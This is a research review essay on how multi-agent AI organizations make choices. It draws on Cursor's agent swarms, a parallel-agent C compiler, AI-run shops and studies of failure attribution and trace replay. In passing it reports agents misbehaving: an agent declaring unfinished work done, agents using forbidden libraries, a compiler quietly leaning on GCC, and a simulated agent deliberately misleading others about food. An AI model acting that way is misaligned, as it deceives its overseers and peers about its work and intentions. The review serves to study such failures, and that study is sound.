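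*The Illusion of the Perpetual Money Machine* (2012) puts more weight on similarity, attributing crashes over seconds and minutes mainly to trading programs that crowd into similar strategies, such as buying whatever is rising. It argues that these programs herd even more than people do. These claims are interpretations, not results of a controlled test. The paper also cites an analysis by the data company Nanex, which found that traders withdrew 99% of quotes within a second without a trade. This resembles the flood of requests in Anthropic's job queue.

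### The first offer wins

The most direct evidence that timing can decide an outcome comes from a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), some agents shopped for customers while others represented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent was told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. It could search, ask questions and receive offers before paying.

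Depending on the model and the market, these agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The least lopsided case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The researchers estimated that answering first usually gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. For the stronger models, the order in which offers arrived mattered, but a business's place in the search results made little difference.

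A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But an agent told to find the lowest price can't verify that it has done so if it pays before comparing offers. Its instructions didn't make the order of arrival a criterion, so a choice that depends on that order lacks the fourth sign of a deliberate choice.

Customers also did worse when their agents had more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait longer for better offers.

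Similarity among the customers' agents matters in this market because, if they all accept the first offer, a business slightly faster than its rivals can win nearly every sale. If some agents waited for three offers, a slower business with better prices would have a chance. Absolute speed doesn't matter, because the same business would still be first if every business answered twice as fast.

### Agents that were asked to cooperate

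The main objection to applying this evidence to AI organizations is that traders and competing sellers share no objective and have no manager. An orchestrator could tell a purchasing agent to wait for three offers, or set one price for each product. An agreement on prices among one firm's own agents would be ordinary management.

Agents also conform when they aren't rivals. The 30 agents that came online together were building one game, and the agents that made ray tracers and compilers were told to work together. Neither a common purpose nor the ability to talk led them to divide the options among themselves. The job queue is a weaker example because the agents shared a system but were each trying to get their own jobs through. None of these results shows what would have happened if an orchestrator had assigned the names, projects or slots beforehand.

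The duplicated branch names didn't require speed either. Agents that each took an hour to choose could have picked the same name if none saw the others' choices first. Even very fast agents could have avoided the clash by starting one at a time and checking which names were taken. Similarity also makes timing less important in such cases, because when 18 agents all choose one name, it doesn't matter which chose first.

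In the job queue, the agents chose the same tactic because they were similar, and their speed determined how much traffic it produced. At one request a second instead of 30, equally similar agents would have sent about 80,000 requests rather than 2.4 million. Using different models might have produced more varied tactics, but a single agent sending thousands of requests a second could still have flooded the system.

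## AI-run projects and businesses observed in operation

Few organizations leave AI agents to work for long without people. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and human developers then review it. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because a developer who asks for a feature, reads the result and accepts it has decided to add it, even if AI wrote every line.

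People also step in often. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late 2025 study in which 68% of agents in regular business use completed at most ten steps before a human intervened. Newer agents may well go further. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code had only partly carried through to released software, because people still do other steps in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so adding more AI does little to make up for a shortage of people.

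In 2026, 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days, doing most of the work of translating Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Several developers have also published detailed accounts of projects and shops in which they tried to keep people out of daily decisions.

### Equal agents and planners at Cursor

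Cursor makes software for programmers. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, spent the winter of 2025–26 getting groups of agents to build a web browser and tried several ways of organizing them.

Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents at first had equal status and shared a file where each could see what the others were doing, claim a task and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two could not write at once. Agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it, so twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. Lin then dropped the lock and had the software reject any change based on an outdated copy of the file. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole. They were busy but made little progress, like the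 simulated organizations that made nearly every decision put before them and solved almost no problems.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the next design, in which a planner wrote out the whole approach, a lead agent carried it out with workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the other agents had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt when agents discovered something new. Lin then let the lead agent plan as it went, without a written plan. It had so many duties that it sometimes stopped launching workers, did the work itself or declared the project finished when it wasn't.

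In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand parts of the goal to subplanners, which can divide them further. Workers carry out single tasks and have no information about the larger system. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that set the task a report of what it did, any concerns, and any departures from the instructions. The planner then decides what to do next.

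Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). The longest run lasted about a week, and the agents wrote over a million lines of code. The browser could show pages from Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly.

No agent had a complete plan for this browser in advance. Lin set the goal before the run, and each worker started with a task already set, but the planners worked out the design during the run as reports came in. The goal and the workers' tasks were therefore more deliberate than the design. Web standards stored with the code, the checks built into the Rust programming language, and comparisons with pictures of correctly displayed pages also guided the agents' work, regardless of the planners' intentions.

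Some of the result was plainly unintended. Lin had told the agents to build the browser from scratch, yet they imported ready-made libraries, including one that handles much of the page layout. One agent brought in an existing JavaScript engine, as a stopgap for someone to replace later, so that it could continue working while other agents finished writing theirs. It would presumably have used theirs if they had finished sooner, so this choice depended on timing. Another agent's decision left JavaScript switched off.

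Lin blames his instructions, which didn't specify which libraries were off limits. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem. "From scratch" was evidently too vague to meet Mintzberg and Waters's first condition, that the intention be precise.

Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Between runs, Lin's team read the logs, rewrote the instructions and redesigned the organization. The team chose the final structure after trying others, which makes it deliberate by Mintzberg and Waters's definition. Lin, however, notes that the structure resembles some human software teams and suggests that this is emergent behaviour, since nobody trained the models to work that way.

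### One manual and two organizations

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes a later comparison at Cursor that comes closer to an experiment. Cursor had the browser project's organization and a redesigned one each build a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both had the same models and time, and neither had internet access or the original code.

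The redesign mainly addressed poor coordination between planners. In the older organization, two planners unaware of each other might build the same component in different places, while two aware of each other might keep reversing each other's changes. In the new one, planners recorded design decisions in shared documents and had to ensure that no two branches of the project decided the same question. A neutral agent resolved conflicting changes, and other agents reviewed the work or split up files that had grown too large. The table compares the two organizations when Grok 4.5 did all the work.

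| | Older organization | Redesigned organization |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Lin's team paused the older organization after less than two hours, while the redesigned one ran for four. The older one's 54 packages included three for SQL, a database query language. Its agents shared one goal and one manual but still built the same thing several times, as we would expect from Hanson's argument about shared values.

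The improvement is the best evidence in these cases that explicit plans and shared records make an AI organization act more like a single planner. But Lin changed many things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the design documents. He also describes only one older and one newer run for each combination of models.

Lin graded the databases with millions of queries whose correct answers were known, and the agents never knew about this test. Every version of the redesigned organization eventually passed all of it. With Fable 5 planning and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, doing the work, the older organization also passed, but its program had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the redesigned organization's. The test results alone would not reveal this difference. The manual specified how the database should answer queries, but how the agents built it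 depended largely on the way they worked together.

Lin also argues that only a few moments in a large project need the strongest models, chiefly when a planner divides the work and makes design decisions. The workers cost $411 when Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5 did the work, compared with $9,373 when GPT-5.5 did both. Composer 2.5 costs much less per word than GPT-5.5 but, as The Decoder points out, performs about as well on benchmarks. The savings therefore don't show that the planners had settled everything important before the workers began, or that less capable workers would have done as well.

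### Sixteen agents and a test suite

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, describes a project run with almost no central direction. Sixteen agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system.

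With no orchestrator, each agent chose its own task, usually the next most obvious one, and claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software made the later one choose again. The order of claims therefore decided which agent did what, which is harmless when the agents are identical and every task gets done.

Equal agents with a similar system of locks had failed at Cursor. One likely reason for the difference is that Carlini's agents each locked a single task, while Cursor's all needed the same file. Carlini's agents also ran on a newer model and had tests that showed what remained to be done. So the two projects don't show whether a large group of agents needs planners.

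Carlini put most of his effort into those tests. He collected existing compiler tests, wrote scripts that tried to build well-known programs, and added checks when he saw the agents making mistakes. He considered this essential because agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem.

When hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single enormous task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled. This let different agents find different bugs, so Carlini had in effect used a test to divide the task himself.

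This is close to an umbrella strategy, with the tests as its limits. All the agents had the same goal from the start, and the compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites. The result would probably have been similar if the agents had done the work in a different order, because the tests were the same whichever part they fixed first. It was less secure near the end of the project, when new features kept breaking old ones and whether something worked could depend on what another agent had added since. Carlini then introduced an automatic check to keep new changes from breaking existing code.

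Where the tests did not cover a goal or were too hard to pass, the result differed from what Carlini intended. He had asked for an optimizing compiler that relied on no outside software. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. The compiler also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, because the agents' code for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini calls this cheating. He also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

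Carlini and Lin set out to make agents work together. In July 2026, however, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately formed an organization with coordinators and rules. This result was emergent from OpenAI's point of view, regardless of what the agents intended.

### A shop with an AI chief executive

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount until one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Anthropic reported that Claudius then announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

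Claudius made an explicit plan, had to carry it out itself, and had no colleagues who could misunderstand it. The plan still went unrealized, which makes it an unrealized intention in Mintzberg and Waters's terms. A single agent is therefore not automatically a unitary rational actor, since it may not keep the same goals from one week to the next. Experiments that use a single agent as the standard for a group avoid this problem only because their tasks are short.

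In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools and two new colleagues. One designed merchandise. The other, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week and demanded to approve all financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many (roughly 89% of the total). Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. The chief executive's policy was a deliberate choice that succeeded in reducing discounts. But if the intention was to stop giving money away, much of the giving had shifted to refunds and store credits, a consistent pattern that nobody seems to have planned.

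The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Seymour. The new tools and models arrived during the same period, and employees were tiring of asking for deals, so the figures don't show how much difference having a chief executive made. In Anthropic's later game-building experiment, appointing a chief executive made little difference. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of onions months ahead, both agents were ready to sign until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some nights the two stopped discussing business and had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

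The choice of Seymour's name is the closest these cases come to a garbage can decision. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, an employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for this, and then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The vote on a name had turned into the choice of a chief executive because of who took part and what they brought up. Anthropic's staff had to step in to give Seymour the job.

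Procedures helped more than the chief executive did. Anthropic required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product, which led to higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises. Anthropic compares such rules to institutional memory. They reminded the agent of the intention when it had to act, so it didn't have to remember a plan it had announced the week before.

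### The missing staff handbook

Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive in the lab's businesses, and other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

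An employee at a store managed by Luna, an AI agent, was late to 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the staff handbook was no longer in its working memory. For months it only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, and then recommended dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

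Andon Labs, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), describes the dismissal as a single event and "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, goes further and suggests that the humans led Luna to the decision. The lab's question may well have influenced her, since asking whether somebody is still a good fit invites a different answer from asking what the policy prescribes next.

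The dismissal looks deliberate because it apparently agreed with an existing rule. But for months Luna, the one manager meant to apply that rule, operated without it. The date of the dismissal, and perhaps the dismissal itself, depended on when Andon Labs chose to intervene. The organization had kept a record of the policy, which Luna was apparently able to find once told to look, but nothing had prompted Luna to consult it before then. This is a problem for the first prediction, which relies partly on stored records.

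Luna presents itself as more independent in *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name. It claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human approval, and to refer matters such as broken tools to a human "Board". The Next Web, however, says that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. Both could be right if Luna makes routine decisions on its own and people prompt the important ones.

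Some routine decisions were also unplanned. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. The surplus covers became a solution looking for a problem, as in the garbage can model of decision-making.

### What is missing from the accounts

These are only a handful of cases, and most of the evidence comes from people describing their own systems. Cursor sells software for running groups of agents, and Barmann sees little purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing its owner. Few projects let outsiders watch the agents directly, as the AI Village does. Even a candid account can leave failures out of its results. Lin wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in the SQLite comparison, but its runs spiralled out of control in ways he hadn't seen with other models. He had no time to adjust the instructions, so he used GPT-5.5 instead. He mentions this in a footnote, but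 the published scores don't include the model whose runs went worst.

None of the cases includes a comparable human organization. Nobody gave a team of human programmers the SQLite manual and the same hidden test, or opened a second shop under a human manager. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would probably have dismissed the late employee much sooner, which is plausible but only his opinion. The duplicated SQL packages at Cursor resemble the duplicated work that Huising's teams found when they mapped their own companies, but these accounts don't show whether AI-run or human-run organizations duplicate more work.

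People also monitored these projects throughout and stepped in when agents overwrote one another's work or elected the wrong chief executive, either by changing the system or by overruling the agents. The finished browser, compiler and shops therefore reflect their designers' intentions more than they would have if the agents had worked alone.

The software projects could still yield better evidence about timing. Cursor timestamps every message and command in its logs so that engineers can replay a session. Restarting a group of agents from a saved point, with the tasks in a different order, would show how much the result depends on that order, but Lin doesn't report trying this. Andon Labs can't run the same test because its employee's 23 shifts can't be repeated.

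## Whether complete records reveal a decision

Luna had an attendance policy on file for months but managed without using it, and Cursor's logs hold every message and command its agents sent. The prediction that AI organizations will act like a single mind relies partly on records like these. Such records help only if they contain the decision as well as the steps, and if the agents read them.

### A garbage can with a complete log

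The university department from the garbage can model got its new head as soon as three problems had moved from that choice to one about equipment. This was a decision by flight, meaning a choice made once its problems have moved elsewhere, though the department's own members might never have noticed. If AI agents ran the department and kept a complete log, a reader could classify the appointment this way from the log.

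But the log would not record a decision to appoint a head and leave the problems unsolved, because nobody made one. It also couldn't show what would have happened if the equipment choice had come up a month later. The process would still be a garbage can process, even if it was well documented. Shen and colleagues' transcripts of the news project are a real example. They contain the team's goal and the formula that contradicted it, but no decision to abandon the goal.

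A record of steps shows what happened and in what order. To show a decision, the record would also need to include what the organization was trying to achieve, which options it considered and why it chose one, all written before it acted.

### A log designed to record decisions

Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, makes the best case for records, with a design that records some of this information as the work is done. Every task starts with a card that states the goal, the required outputs and the criteria for completion. An agent that takes the card gets temporary permission to use particular files and tools. It submits its result as a claim, with evidence, a level of confidence and the cost. A separate agent reviews the work and accepts or rejects it. A program with no language model in it checks that each change comes from an agent authorized to make it, and adds accepted changes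 to a log that no agent can edit or delete.

This log would be good evidence of a prior intention, the first sign of a deliberate choice, because the card predates the work. It would be weaker evidence of the second sign, that the agents shared the intention, because it would show that an agent accepted the card but not that the goal guided what the agent did.

Zhu's log records observable facts, such as who acted, under what authority and on what evidence, and deliberately omits the agents' private reasoning. The log is therefore useful even if agents describe their reasoning inaccurately, but it may not show why a reviewer approved something. Suppose two agents are preparing sound proposals for storing customer data, and the reviewer approves the first before the second arrives. The log would contain a goal, evidence and a valid approval, but it couldn't show which proposal the reviewer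 would have chosen if both had been ready. Zhu proposes measuring the share of important changes backed by valid authority and evidence. An organization could score 100% on this measure even if its reviewers had always approved whichever proposal arrived first.

If the organization loses its working files, a program can rebuild the state of each task by reapplying the logged changes in order, provided that the documents those changes refer to still exist. Rebuilding the state doesn't repeat the reasoning behind the changes, so it can't show whether new reasoning would have led to different ones.

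Zhu built a prototype and ran small tests. They show that the design can work, but not that it works better than other designs. The guarantees also fail if an agent has a password or tool that bypasses the program.

### What researchers find in traces

Researchers who study traces have mostly looked for the causes of failures, not for decisions. The two tasks are related because both require identifying which step determined the outcome.

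*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups, covering how people specify and design the system, how agents work together, and how they check the work and decide when to stop. The INSEAD paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* later re-sorted these failures. Re-sorting the labels can't make them more accurate, so any mistakes in the original catalogue carry over to the INSEAD paper.

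The labels come from reading finished traces. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading alone can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) illustrates the problem by applying the catalogue to successful runs as well as failed ones. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking is a more plausible cause, since it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. But hard tasks could also produce this difference by making both bad checks and failure more likely.

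Readers also overlook failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without an error signal. For *MASIF* (2026), a language model searched 1,828 traces for less obvious failures, and two people then audited 45 of the traces. Between them, they found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five appeared in both people's audits.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could name the agent and step responsible for a failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the decisive error in each failure, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have let the system succeed. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion.

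Those logs contained only what the agents produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with full traces, which also include each agent's instructions and the messages it received. In some tests, the diagnosing system could also rerun the agents from a suspected step.

| Evidence available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, outputs only (best results) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
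| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Fuller records help, especially with finding the step, but the best method still named the wrong step two-thirds of the time. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and results have since improved on some benchmarks. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single agents out of one test because systems could already diagnose their failures almost perfectly, and kept 1,750 runs by groups of agents. Researchers had inserted one error into each run in that benchmark, and such an error is probably easier to find than the interrelated mistakes in a natural failure. High scores can also be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis in which always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures in existing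 benchmarks.

Which step counts as the decisive error also depends on a rule about responsibility that the trace doesn't contain. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4, a checking agent approves it at step 6, and the task fails. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is at step 4, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would choose step 6, because the organization could still have recovered if the checker had caught the error.

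*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct explanation. Three experts read full traces of 289 runs and marked every step they thought contributed to failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. The experts sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept writing code. A plan that specified the method in advance might have settled such disagreements. If the agents had no such plan, each expert had to supply one, and a reader looking for the organization's intention could easily do the same.

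### Notes that agents rarely reopen

Even a record that contains a decision helps the organization only if agents consult it. The AI Village, a public project run by the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents shared goals, a group chat, email and their own computers, and lets them work for weeks. It has grown from four agents to 27 and runs them for eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of the project.

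After every 40 actions, an agent in the Village chooses what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. The reasoning and doubts behind a conclusion tend to disappear first. An agent running on Opus 4.5 wrote, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." Within a session, agents often catch mistakes by checking their action logs, but after several summaries they may treat a conclusion as settled even if the original check was incomplete. Other agents may then build on that conclusion.

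This loss can turn an accidental choice into a policy. If an agent inherits the instruction "use supplier A" without the reason, it can't tell whether its predecessors compared ten suppliers or took the first one that replied. It may follow the instruction deliberately and consistently in either case. Someone who read only the later part of the record would see a clear intention carried out, even if supplier A was originally chosen because it replied first.

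Kozobarich found that the agents write exhaustive notes but seldom reread them. They write guides for newcomers without directing newcomers to them, and they relearn lessons they have already written down. They can now search the Village's history but rarely use it. This is an observer's account with no counts or comparison group, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it matches what happened with Luna's staff handbook.

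*TerraLingua* (2026) measures how widely texts spread among agents in a simulated world. The agents search a grid for food, reproduce, and die after at most 100 time steps, but the texts they write can outlast them. On average, a text reached about 41% of the agents in a community and 6% of those outside it. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined communities, which they identified partly by which agents exchanged texts.

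In one version, agents could write texts but never see existing ones. These populations lasted an average of 2,251 time steps, compared with 1,671 in the main version, and wrote a great many texts. But later texts built little on earlier ones, as we would expect when no agent could read them. Counting documents would therefore greatly overstate such an organization's memory.

Giving agents more history didn't necessarily help. When agents had access to their last 20 time steps instead of only one, populations lasted 755 steps on average and each agent wrote about half as many texts. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded the agents. They used one fairly small model, so larger models might handle more history better, and they ran each version only five times.

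These problems are at least partly fixable. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent did better when a procedure made it research prices before answering a customer. Designers could similarly require an agent to look up earlier decisions before it acts on a related matter. They could also make sure summaries keep the reason for each conclusion and any remaining doubts.

### What written reasoning adds

Many traces include reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted, a kind of record that human organizations rarely have. This reasoning can reveal an intention that the agent's public messages hide. In TerraLingua, one agent posted a warning that food was sparse in the south. In its private reasoning, the agent wrote that the warning was meant to mislead the others and keep the path clear for itself. Zhu's log, which leaves out private reasoning, would have contained only the warning.

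However, an agent's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to its actions. Mismatches between reasoning and action make up 13.2% of the failures, not of all actions, in Cemri and colleagues' catalogue, and a mismatch may be a simple slip. A match doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the action either. For example, a shopping agent that always takes the first offer could explain each time that the price was good, and the price might in fact be good.

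A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the choice changes. When Fish and colleagues replaced sentences in pricing agents' plans, the next prices moved slightly in the expected direction, so the plans had some influence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that placed the same wrong claim either in a model's own reasoning or in text attributed to a user, a tool or memory. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was attributed to one of these other sources. A model may therefore build on a mistake in its own reasoning that it would have corrected elsewhere.

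These experiments show that an agent's written reasoning can affect what it does, but they don't show that the reasoning includes everything that affected the choice. The reasoning is useful evidence of what one agent intended, but not of an intention the agents shared.

### Restarting an organization from a saved state

An experimenter can save AI agents' files, messages and memories partway through a project and restart from that point, which is impossible with a human committee. The experimenter can leave some reruns unchanged and delay one message by an hour in others. The experimenter can also replace one agent with another that has the same role and information, to test whether the outcome depended on who took part.

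The unchanged reruns show how much the outcome varies by chance, and Canale and Soulis found that it can vary a great deal. They had single agents do back-office work for a simulated online retailer and selected 143 runs, made up of successes and of failures that the agents had tended to repeat. They restored each run to an early step, had the agent take the same action again, and let it continue five times. In 40 of the 143 runs, at least two of the five continuations reversed the original result. An experimenter who reran one of these 40 only once, with a delayed message, might easily mistake a chance reversal for an effect of the delay.

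They then tested corrections on 62 failures that were stable under this check. A diagnosing model chose one action to replace, and the original agent continued from there. With the best of 13 models, the success rate was 51.3 percentage points higher than in the unchanged reruns, though for five failures no model found an action that helped. Changing a single step can therefore be enough to alter the outcome of a long run, but the original mistake may have come before the corrected step.

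The same comparison would work for timing. Let *Y* be 1 if the organization makes a particular choice, such as buying from supplier A, and 0 otherwise. With *k* reruns of each kind, the estimated effect of the delay is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(\text{original timing}) \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Y_j(\text{delayed message})$$

Suppose the organization buys from A in eight of ten reruns with the original timing and three of ten with the delay. The estimated effect is 50 percentage points, but a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if timing made no difference. With twenty reruns of each kind and the same percentages, that probability falls to about 0.4%.

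Several studies already use parts of this method. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe DoVer, which edits a plan or message at a saved step and lets the agents continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that repeats one step many times and measures how the range of outcomes shifts, but validates it only on artificial cases. In ChainSWE, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe, coding agents worked through a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9% when the code was reset to a correct version each time, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. These experiments change the content of a message, an action or the code, rather than when it arrives. The ChainSWE result still suggests that order could matter because an agent that starts later inherits more of the others' mistakes.

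A restart is a fair test only if the saved state includes everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a program that followed fixed rules and used tools that failed at random. They restored identical copies of 24 saved states. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The final scores never differed, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem.

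Experimenters often can't control the randomness of a model that runs on another company's computers, so they have to compare how often each outcome occurs over many reruns instead of expecting two runs to match.

A harder problem is that experimenters can't return customers, suppliers and websites to an earlier state along with the agents. An experimenter can record a supplier's replies and reuse them, but only while the agents keep asking the same questions. If a delayed message leads the purchasing agent to ask about a different product, the experimenter has no recorded reply to give it. A simulated supplier could answer, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

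Rerunning a large organization would also take a lot of computation. Forty reruns of a project like Cursor's browser could mean forty weeks of work by up to 2,000 agents. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) also points out that later steps in a rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Its system replays a single decision with edited information instead of repeating the task. This takes much less computation, but it shows only how one agent's choice would change. For example, a replay might show that a purchasing agent would choose a different supplier if a message arrived late, but not whether its orchestrator would then overrule it.
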